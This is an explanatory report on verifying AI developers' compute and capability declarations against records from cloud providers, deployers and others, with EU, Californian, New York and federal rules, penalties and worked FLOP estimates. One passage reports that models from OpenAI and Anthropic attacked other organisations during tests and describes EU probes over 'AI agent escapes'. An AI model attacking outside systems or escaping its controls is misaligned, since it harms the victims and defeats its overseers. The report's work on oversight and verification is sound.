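# Checking AI developers' and deployers' reports on capability and compute against each other

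## Who in an AI supply chain can report on the same fact?

A cross-party consistency check compares reports by two or more parties on the same fact, or on facts that constrain each other. Several companies usually stand between the chips that train an AI model and the people who use it, and more than one of them often knows something about the same fact, so a regulator can compare their reports.

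Suppose a law requires AI developers to declare any training run above a certain size. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company declares that it trained several small models over the summer, all under the limit. The cloud company keeps its own record of how many chips the developer rented and for how long, because it has to send an invoice. If the invoice covers far more chip time than those models would need, somebody should ask what the rest was for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same arrangement, in which the developer reports its computing use to the cloud company, which compares the report with actual usage and flags inconsistencies for investigation. The paper offers this as an illustration, not as an account of a working system.

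### The parties and the terms

The chip maker designs and sells the processors. The compute provider owns the data-centre hardware on which models train and run. The developer trains a base model and makes it available to others, and a downstream modifier trains that model further and offers the result. A host runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. The deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, uses the model in a product or in its own work, and the user types the questions.

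One company can hold several roles in the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and found a network with loops rather than a single line from chip to user. OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. In other links, different companies hold each role. One entry shows ByteDance getting OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure, which makes the developer, host and deployer three different companies. The map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals, which a regulator would also need.

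A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A capability claim states what a model can or cannot do, usually based on a test score. The score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to draw out what the model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's list of elicitation methods, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), better prompts, several copies of a model working together, and connections to outside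 tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator app, which can improve a system's mathematics without changing the model. Two honest testers can therefore report different scores for the same model.

### Who observes what

In the table, "observes" means a party has its own record or can take its own measurement. "Infers" means it can work something out from other things it sees. "Repeats" means it knows only what others have told it, if anything. The table treats each role as a separate company and assumes that the downstream modifier and the host each have a copy of the model. The compute provider's column is largely based on Heim and colleagues, and the other entries are based on what each role involves.

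| Fact | Chip maker | Compute provider | Developer | Downstream modifier | Host | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours used in training | Infers a ceiling from sales | Observes | Observes | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Parameters and training data | Repeats | Infers loosely | Observes | Observes parameters, repeats data | Observes parameters, repeats data | Repeats | Repeats |
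| Test scores | Repeats | Repeats | Observes | Observes | Observes | Observes | Infers |
| Identity of the served model | Repeats | Repeats | Infers | Infers | Observes | Infers | Infers |
| Usage volume | Repeats | Infers | Repeats | Repeats | Observes | Observes its own share | Observes own use |
| Incidents | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats | Infers from logs | Observes | Observes |

Chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are the most promising fact to cross-check, because two separate companies have their own reasons to keep good records of them. The provider needs them for billing, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find this data "highly difficult or impossible" to alter. The developer probably tracks the same use closely to control its costs, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out, though that paper also identifies sorting the hours by purpose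 as the hard part. Providers often collect data on power draw and network traffic. With it, they could probably tell large-scale training from the everyday running of a finished model, but not which experiment belonged to which model.

Anyone with a copy of a model can count its parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Only the developer has a full view of the training data, because the finished model does not come with a list of what went into it, and compute providers by design do not normally inspect their customers' code or data. Companies that sell or label data see their own contribution, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives data providers their own role in the supply chain for this kind of reason. But a supplier that delivered a million labelled examples cannot tell whether the developer used all of them or used them twice.

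Test scores are much easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. However, a deployer tests whatever the host serves, and only the host directly observes what that is. The host may also add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the chain sees only the prompts it added, although any prompt in the chain can change the model's behaviour. A low score might therefore come from a different model, or from the right model given an unhelpful instruction.

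When a deployer buys access to a model from a host, both can report usage volume, because the host counts the requests it serves and the deployer counts the requests it sends. But if a developer publishes the model's weights for download, a company can run the model on its own machines, and no one upstream has a count to compare with the company's.

Deployers and users, at the other end of the chain, see the harm from an incident first but often struggle to explain it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not know that it created a risk; and some risks arise only when several companies' components interact. When a system discriminates, the cause may be the base model, a later modification or the deployer's use of the system, and *Disclosure and Evaluation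 as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that providers and deployers may blame each other. Two reports may therefore agree that an incident happened but contradict each other about its cause.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Two matching reports are worth something only if they would probably not have matched had the claim been false. In symbols, the strength of the evidence is

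P(reports agree | claim true) / P(reports agree | claim false).

In an invented example, one declaration in ten is false, and the provider's record matches 95% of honest declarations and 5% of false ones. An honest declaration is then 19 times as likely to match as a false one. A match cuts the chance that the declaration is false from 10% to about 0.6%. A mismatch raises it to about 68%, which is ample reason to ask questions but a weak basis for a fine. These results depend on three conditions.

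Both reports must concern the same quantity, or honest parties will disagree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a data-centre operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP while its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The 50% gap is honest, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Definitions can reduce such gaps but not eliminate them. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which looks at what developers disclose about training, reproduces guidance that asks for compute across all stages of training, to one significant figure, along with the method of measurement. A declared 1 × 10^25 could then stand for anything from 0.95 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25. Any rule needs a tolerance, the largest discrepancy it accepts as honest error, and rounding this coarse uses up much of it.

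The second party must also have its own source of knowledge. If a deployer copies the developer's compute figure into its own filing, the ratio of the two figures will be 1 whether the original is right or wrong, and the regulator will learn nothing from the match. Digital signatures do not fix this, because a developer can sign a false figure. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements about training that are bound to the exact model file, so that whoever receives the file can confirm which model the statements describe. This helps guard against swapped files, but *Position* (2026), a paper calling for shared technical protocols in AI governance, distinguishes the integrity of a report from its truthfulness, which only outside validation can establish.

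Finally, the two parties must not gain from the same lie. If a provider would lose its biggest customer when a training run is found to be over the limit, it might let through 60% of false declarations instead of 5%. The ratio would then drop from 19 to about 1.6, and a match would leave a 6.6% chance that the declaration is false, only slightly better than the 10% at the start. Cen and colleagues record that Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud arm also supplies Anthropic with computing power. These ties are a reason not to treat the two companies as financially independent, though they are not evidence that either misreports anything. Some developers own their data centres outright. Heim and colleagues sensibly want the same duties to apply to in-house computing, but a duty to report does not create a second observer. All of these problems can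 arise without collusion, which is a further problem in which the parties agree to file matching false reports.

### Three ways to compare

The simplest check compares two reports of the same fact. The developer and the provider each report the chip-hours for a given period, and a regulator subtracts one figure from the other. If the difference is within the tolerance, the regulator doesn't pursue it. If it is larger, at least one figure is wrong or the two companies measured different things, and the regulator can't tell which from the difference alone.

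A second kind uses arithmetic to link different facts. The number of chips, their speed and their running time together limit how much computation a developer can have performed, so a developer that discloses its hardware and the length of its run also discloses an upper limit on its training compute. The same reasoning works for an entire data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer might prove that it did not carry out a large training run by accounting for every job its chips performed and showing that the jobs add up to the total capacity. If a data centre could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter and its verified jobs come to 2 × 10^25, the missing 10^25 might be idle time or an undeclared run, but it is too small to contain a run of 2 × 10^25. Such checks are often most useful because they can rule out a violation without revealing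 what the chips were doing. The developer could still have done the rest of the work in somebody else's data centre, so the sum has to cover every provider it uses.

A report can also be checked against observed behaviour. A deployer can run the developer's published test on the model it bought, or send a host a series of questions and compare the answers with those of a reference copy. The second party need not file anything or hold any records, so this is the natural check for test scores and for the identity of the served model. It is also the easiest check to misread, because elicitation, hidden prompts and chance all affect the results. A difference means little unless the set-ups match and the comparison is repeated enough times.

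### Where the idea stands

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers keep records and verify what their customers declare. They rate record keeping as highly feasible with current tools, and estimating large workloads as feasible too. Providers cannot currently verify which data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without examining the developer's code or data. Heim and colleagues present the proposal as a conceptual model, not a policy ready for adoption.

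Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go further, but for a setting in which states check one another. States would confirm that declared uses of computing power are accurate and comply with the rules, then that no large undeclared uses exist. They would use six largely independent layers of checks. One is in the chips, two rely on devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies). Independence makes the layers valuable, since a layer that only copied another's figure would add no evidence. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly conclude that states should combine several tools because each is imperfect. They judged that rules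 about data-centre computation were not yet verifiable but could become so with about five years of serious effort.

Both plans concentrate on data centres and give much less detail on what a deployer could add, and there is also less evidence about deployers. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the documented features of four commercial services (AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI) and concluded that voluntary governance alone could not sustain verification of models in use. Its ratings are interpretive, and it does not cover models that companies run for themselves. In hiring, where employers buy AI screening tools from vendors, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) finds that regulators rely on documents and audit reports instead of direct access to the systems, which makes inaccurate reports hard to catch. A full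 scheme, in which developers and deployers both file reports and a regulator routinely compares them, remains a proposal, and no regulator appears to run one for AI.

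## What must each party report by law, and what does a false report cost?

Nearly every legal duty to report on a large AI model falls on its developer. The EU, California and New York have rules for companies that train the biggest models, but none of them requires the compute provider to report the same training run to the same authority. A US executive order set out a plan that came closer to requiring both reports, but Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025, after just under fifteen months.

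Most of these rules use training compute to decide which companies they cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the usual reason: larger training runs have produced more capable models, and many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and a New York bill among the laws and drafts that base duties on computing power or development costs. A developer close to a threshold therefore has a motive to report a low figure, so a second source for that figure would be useful.

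### What the EU asks of developers

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks and go into many products) poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

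The developer must also tell the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it has two weeks from when the model meets this condition or when the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the two weeks can start before training ends. The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. That probably means a compute estimate, for which the Commission's guidelines accept a 30% margin.

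Only the developer has to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission can itself designate the model once it "becomes aware" of it, but Article 52 doesn't require compute providers or deployers to tell the Commission about the model. A scientific panel can send an alert, but the article doesn't give the panel access to a cloud company's billing records. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, which helps a little because a cloud company or a competitor could notice that a model it knows to be very large is missing.

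Developers must also write two versions of their documentation. Annex XI of the Act covers the version for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. This version includes the computing resources used in training. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what goes to "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model. The list includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, intended tasks, input and output formats and some information about the training data, but not training compute.

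The *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to a voluntary code of practice for developers, shows how differently it treats the three audiences:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
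| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each type of chip | A range in months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |
| Evidence of the model's identity | Yes, where available | Yes, where available | Nothing |

Downstream providers should get the information in their column without having to ask. The AI Office gets the information in its column only on request, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

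A downstream provider therefore has no compute figure and cannot calculate one. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, but the form gives a downstream provider only a range for the number of parameters, such as 100 to 500 billion, and nothing for the amount of data. The missing figure probably weakens a cross-party check very little, because a downstream provider that received it from the developer could only repeat it.

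The missing evidence of identity may matter more. For a model distributed as a file, the form suggests a secure hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A downstream provider with its own copy could calculate the hash and compare the two. That would be a real second observation, but the hash goes to the other two audiences, which are less likely to have the file.

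The AI Office can also compare the developer's figures with one another. The form's sample entries illustrate this, though they don't describe a single model. One entry gives 400,000 days of use for Nvidia's A100 chip and 200,000 days for the faster H100. At the chips' advertised peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, that allows at most about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Another entry gives a training compute of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both entries described the same model, its chips would have run at about 86% of their peak speed throughout, roughly double what large training runs usually achieve, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask questions. But the developer supplies all the figures, so if it invents one, it can calculate the others to match.

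Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. So a developer that understates an open model's compute can avoid producing the documentation that might have exposed the understatement.

### Who else can speak up in the EU

Article 89(2) of the Act gives downstream providers the right to complain about a developer. The Commission set up a way to do this with its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company fills in and signs a form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, and gives reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission encourages supporting evidence and treats complaints as confidential, but it doesn't accept anonymous ones. A company that depends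 on a developer for its main product might well hesitate to put its name on the form.

The complaint channel covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, whose duties include documentation, copyright, incident reports and the evaluation of the riskiest models. The duty to notify the Commission at 10^25 FLOP is in Article 52, so a complaint about a missing notification does not clearly fall within the channel. A downstream provider could perhaps argue that the developer had failed to meet the duties that come with systemic risk. But it would need some evidence about compute, and the documentation contains none.

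A downstream provider is much better placed to complain about capabilities. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits developers that sign it to answer a downstream provider's requests for further information about a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, if the provider needs that information to integrate the model and comply with the law. The provider can then test the model, compare the results with the written answer, and attach both to a complaint.

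Compute providers, which would have the most useful evidence about training compute, have no equivalent right. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to people and organisations generally, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 and sends downstream providers to their own channel. People with a professional connection to AI providers or deployers can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, but it is not obvious whether an employee of a cloud company that only rents out chips would qualify.

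According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer has complied. This power applies only to the developer, so the Commission cannot use it to order a cloud company to hand over its usage records. It could probably ask the developer for the cloud company's invoices, though. The developer has a reason to change them, but forging another company's invoice is much riskier than choosing a convenient estimate.

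The European Commission can also examine the model directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This includes all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more where the evaluation requires it. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This access gives the Commission its own evidence about capabilities, but it helps less with training compute, because a finished model contains no record of the chip-hours used to train it.

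Under the same regulation, a downstream complainant can comment before the Commission closes proceedings that began with the complaint. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such as a false figure from the developer.

EU law comes closest to requiring two reports on the same fact in its rules on serious incidents. Developers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents to the AI Office. Once the rules for "high-risk" systems (for example, those that sort job applications) apply, Article 26 of the Act will require their deployers to report a serious incident first to the system's provider and then to the national authority. The developer and the deployer could then each report the same incident, but to different authorities, and somebody would have to bring the reports together.

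### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, and used it that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal information requests. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

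The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information. The Swiss news agency AWP reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models attacked other organisations during tests. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, although these could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

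None of these steps appears to concern a false compute figure. But more than one party observed the hacking, since the organisations that the models attacked should have their own logs. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The developers' answer would be stronger if the Commission compared it with the victims' records, but Article 91 gives the Commission no power to demand those records.

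The Commission probably knows about the wider problem. Its own research centre published the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which discusses how to estimate training compute and how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents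 to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 does not require a developer to report how much compute it used. The developer decides for itself whether any of its training runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and if it concludes that none did, it doesn't have to file anything. The cloud company that rented out the chips has no duty to report the run either, so the state has no compute figures from either company to compare.

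Incidents are again a partial exception, because the Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for both developers and members of the public to report them. A deployer can therefore report the same incident as the developer, or one that the developer left out. But it is not required to, so the state can infer almost nothing from the absence of a second report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly follows California's law. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that operates in both states may have to report the same incident to two regulators. If the regulators share the reports, they can check whether they are consistent, but both reports would still come from the same company.

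Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could partly serve as a cross-party check by comparing a developer's statements with documents that other companies wrote, such as cloud invoices. The check is more useful if the auditor can ask the cloud company for those invoices directly, because an auditor that sees only what the developer supplies will mostly learn whether those documents are consistent with each other.

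### The federal order that asked both sides

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the Department of Commerce on the training of models that used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Their reports had to cover how they protected the training run and the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power to the department. A cluster counted as large if its chips shared one data centre and a fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

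The two thresholds fit together reasonably well. A cluster just large enough to be reportable would need 10^6 seconds, or a little under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and about 29 days at 40% utilisation. So the government would have had a list of the places where a reportable run could finish within about a month, and a list of the runs developers reported. A cluster half that size could do the same work in twice the time, and nobody would have to report the cluster.

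However, developers reported their runs, while cluster owners reported only what their machines could do, not what customers did with them. Comparing the reports could therefore expose a declared run that was too large for any known cluster. The comparison was weak at catching an undeclared run, which is the more likely form of cheating, because the cluster owner's report would have been the same whether or not the developer declared the run.

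A third part of the order would have helped with this, but only for foreign customers. It told the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department proposed those rules in January 2024, and they would also have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. In September 2024 it proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. It had finalized neither proposal when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

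No general duty on US cloud companies to report their customers' training runs appears to have replaced it. Export controls still apply to these companies. In May 2025 the Department of Commerce warned that a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a customer will use its chips to train a model for certain military or weapons purposes on behalf of a company based in China or another restricted country. That gives cloud companies a reason to find out who some of their customers are, but it does not require regular reports that anyone could check against a developer's.

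### What a false report costs

The maximum penalties differ by several orders of magnitude. The EU figures come from the European Commission's *Article 101* page and, for AI systems, from Mondaq.

| Law | Who pays | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Developers of general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; ignoring a request; other breaches | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
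| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Providers of AI systems | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or an assessment body | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; missing reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | False statements; missing reports | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
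| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded), through the Defense Production Act | Companies with a duty to report | Wilful failure to provide information | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |

The two limits in Article 101 are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while a small one could in theory owe €15 million, even if that is more than it earns in a year. The Commission has to show intent or negligence, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. An honest estimate that turns out somewhat wrong should not lead to a fine. These fines are maximums, and whether they deter anyone also depends on the chance of getting caught.

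Article 101 applies only to the developer. A cloud company that helped a customer disguise a training run would face no fine under it, even though its cooperation might have made the false figure believable.

In California, the wording of the law may matter more than the size of the penalty. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how the developer manages it, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false compute figure would fall under the ban only if it misled people about the risk or how the developer manages it.

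In the US, companies have paid only over claims they made to customers and investors, and authorities brought those cases under older laws. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after the regulator found it had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 over claims including that it was the first regulated AI financial adviser. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, obtained $193,000 from DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

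A fourth case comes closer to a cross-party check. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The resulting order required Workado to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support with evidence and to write to its customers, but the company didn't have to pay anything.

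## Can a developer's compute figure be checked against its compute provider's records?

A compute provider's billing records can confirm how many chips a developer rented and for how long. They are a much rougher check on training compute, which also depends on how much of the chips' capacity was used and on which computation counts as training. Even so, a regulator with access to the records could rule out some false declarations and find chip time that the developer needs to explain.

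### Two formulas for training compute

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives two formulas for training compute and lets developers use either, or another method that is accurate enough. The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. If a developer adds or removes chips partway through training, it applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

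The architecture-based estimate leaves the chips out:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), counted each time the model trains on them. One of the Commission's example models trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The formula ignores some smaller jobs, such as relating the tokens in a long text to each other, but this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and gets 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

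The inputs come from different companies:

| Input | Who has their own knowledge of it |
|---|---|
| N and L (chips and running time) | Developer and compute provider |
| H (peak speed) | Chip maker, but it depends on a setting the developer chooses |
| U (utilisation) | Developer; the provider can sometimes estimate it |
| P (parameters) | Developer and anyone with a copy of the model |
| D (training tokens) | Developer |

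N and L, which together give the chip-hours, are therefore the only inputs for which the developer and the provider both have good records. To convert chip-hours to FLOP, the provider has to ask the developer for the other inputs or make assumptions about them.

Utilisation is the hardest input to guess. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives a usual range of 20% to 60%, so one run could do three times as much computation as another in the same number of chip-hours. The European Commission had to guess utilisation for one of its own examples, a language model whose developer had published only that training took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50% and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20%, the estimate would have been 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

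Peak speed is easier to look up, but it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts operations equally in every number format, so a provider's estimate that assumed 16-bit arithmetic could be wrong by a factor of two if the customer had trained in 8-bit.

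### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer declares that figure. Its provider's invoices show 7 million H100-hours. The provider's estimate depends on the utilisation it assumes:

| Assumed utilisation | Compute from 7 million H100-hours | Multiple of the declared figure |
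|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 |
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 |

If the chips ran at about 25% of their peak speed, the invoices match the developer's declared figure. That speed is rather slow for a large run but within the usual range. If they ran at 40%, the invoices cover about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP more than the developer declared, or about 2.6 million chip-hours.

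The developer may have spent those hours on a run that went wrong and had to start again, or on experiments, such as training many small models to choose the settings for the large one. It may also have undercounted. If the model had really trained on about 24 trillion tokens, the final run would have used the full 7 million hours. The invoice would be the same in all three cases.

Ordinary breakdowns wouldn't explain a gap this large. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and *Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only 1%.

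The provider's more detailed records could help tell the explanations apart. Small experiments should appear as many short jobs on a few chips each, and a failed run as a large job that stopped before another large job began. An undercounted run would probably look like one long job on most of the cluster. None of these patterns is conclusive, but a regulator could ask the developer for an explanation and check whether its dates and chip counts match the records.

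The provider's total is most useful as an upper limit on the compute used in the final training run. An H100 running at full 16-bit speed would need about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. If a developer trained in 16-bit, used no other chips and rented fewer H100-hours than that, its model must be under the threshold. The regulator wouldn't need to know the utilisation, the number of parameters or anything about the data.

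### How closely honest estimates agree

*Training Compute Thresholds* provides the best evidence on honest disagreement. It applies both formulas to 23 models from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The models' developers had published the details that the formulas need.

The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation (the spread around that average) of 0.68. The study also reports an R² of 0.897, meaning that one estimate accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. But R² can be high even when the two estimates for each model differ considerably. If the models differ in size by factors of hundreds or thousands, two rough methods will still agree about which ones are large. The average and standard deviation are more useful to a regulator deciding how to treat a single declaration.

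The study recommends making developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. The hardware-based estimate includes everything the chips did, so it can reveal work that the developer left out of the architecture-based one. The architecture-based estimate is comparable across different chips and data centres. A large gap between the two would be a reason to ask for the underlying figures. Reporting both should add little work, since large developers already track their chip use.

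To decide whether a model exceeds a threshold, the study would take the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. In the worked example, 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^25 give about 7.9 × 10^24. This is sensible when both figures are reported honestly but are imprecise. If one is badly wrong, though, the average won't show how far apart they are, so a regulator should look at both figures before combining them.

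Dual reporting is good at finding mistakes, but the study concedes that it can't detect fraud.

### DeepSeek-V3: two figures from one company

DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released in December 2024, is a useful case because DeepSeek published the inputs to both formulas. Its technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and about 2.66 million chip-hours of main training on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The model is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

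For this kind of model, P should include only the active parameters. The architecture-based estimate is then 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With all 671 billion parameters, the estimate would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the EU's threshold instead of a third of it. A regulator making this mistake would accuse an honest developer of understating its compute by a factor of about 18.

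The H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100, so 2.66 million H800 hours could produce at most about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that format. DeepSeek's chips would have needed about 35% utilisation to perform 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the usual range. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and measured against the faster 8-bit peak speed, utilisation is about 17%, a little below that range.

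The figures fit together reasonably well, and nothing in the calculation suggests that they are false, but all of them come from DeepSeek. If the true numbers of tokens and chip-hours were both twice what DeepSeek reported, the implied utilisation would still be 35%. Confirming the figures would require a record of the chip-hours from outside DeepSeek.

### How large a difference should a regulator accept?

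The European Commission allows a developer's compute estimate to be off by up to 30% of the reported figure. If a developer honestly reports R, the true figure should lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers sometimes have to make the estimate before training ends.

No equivalent margin exists for compute providers, because they don't have to report. If they got the same one, two honest reports could differ by quite a lot. With a true figure of 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, one company could report 7 × 10^24, since 1.3 × 7 = 9.1, and the other could report 13 × 10^24, since 0.7 × 13 = 9.1. The largest honest ratio is therefore

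1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86.

This tolerance is very generous. A developer could use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declare just under 10^25, while its provider correctly reported 1.8 × 10^25. The ratio would be slightly over 1.8, so the declaration would pass the comparison, and the regulator would know only that both reports could be honest. Yet the model would be far above the EU's threshold, and the developer's figure would be well outside the 30% margin.

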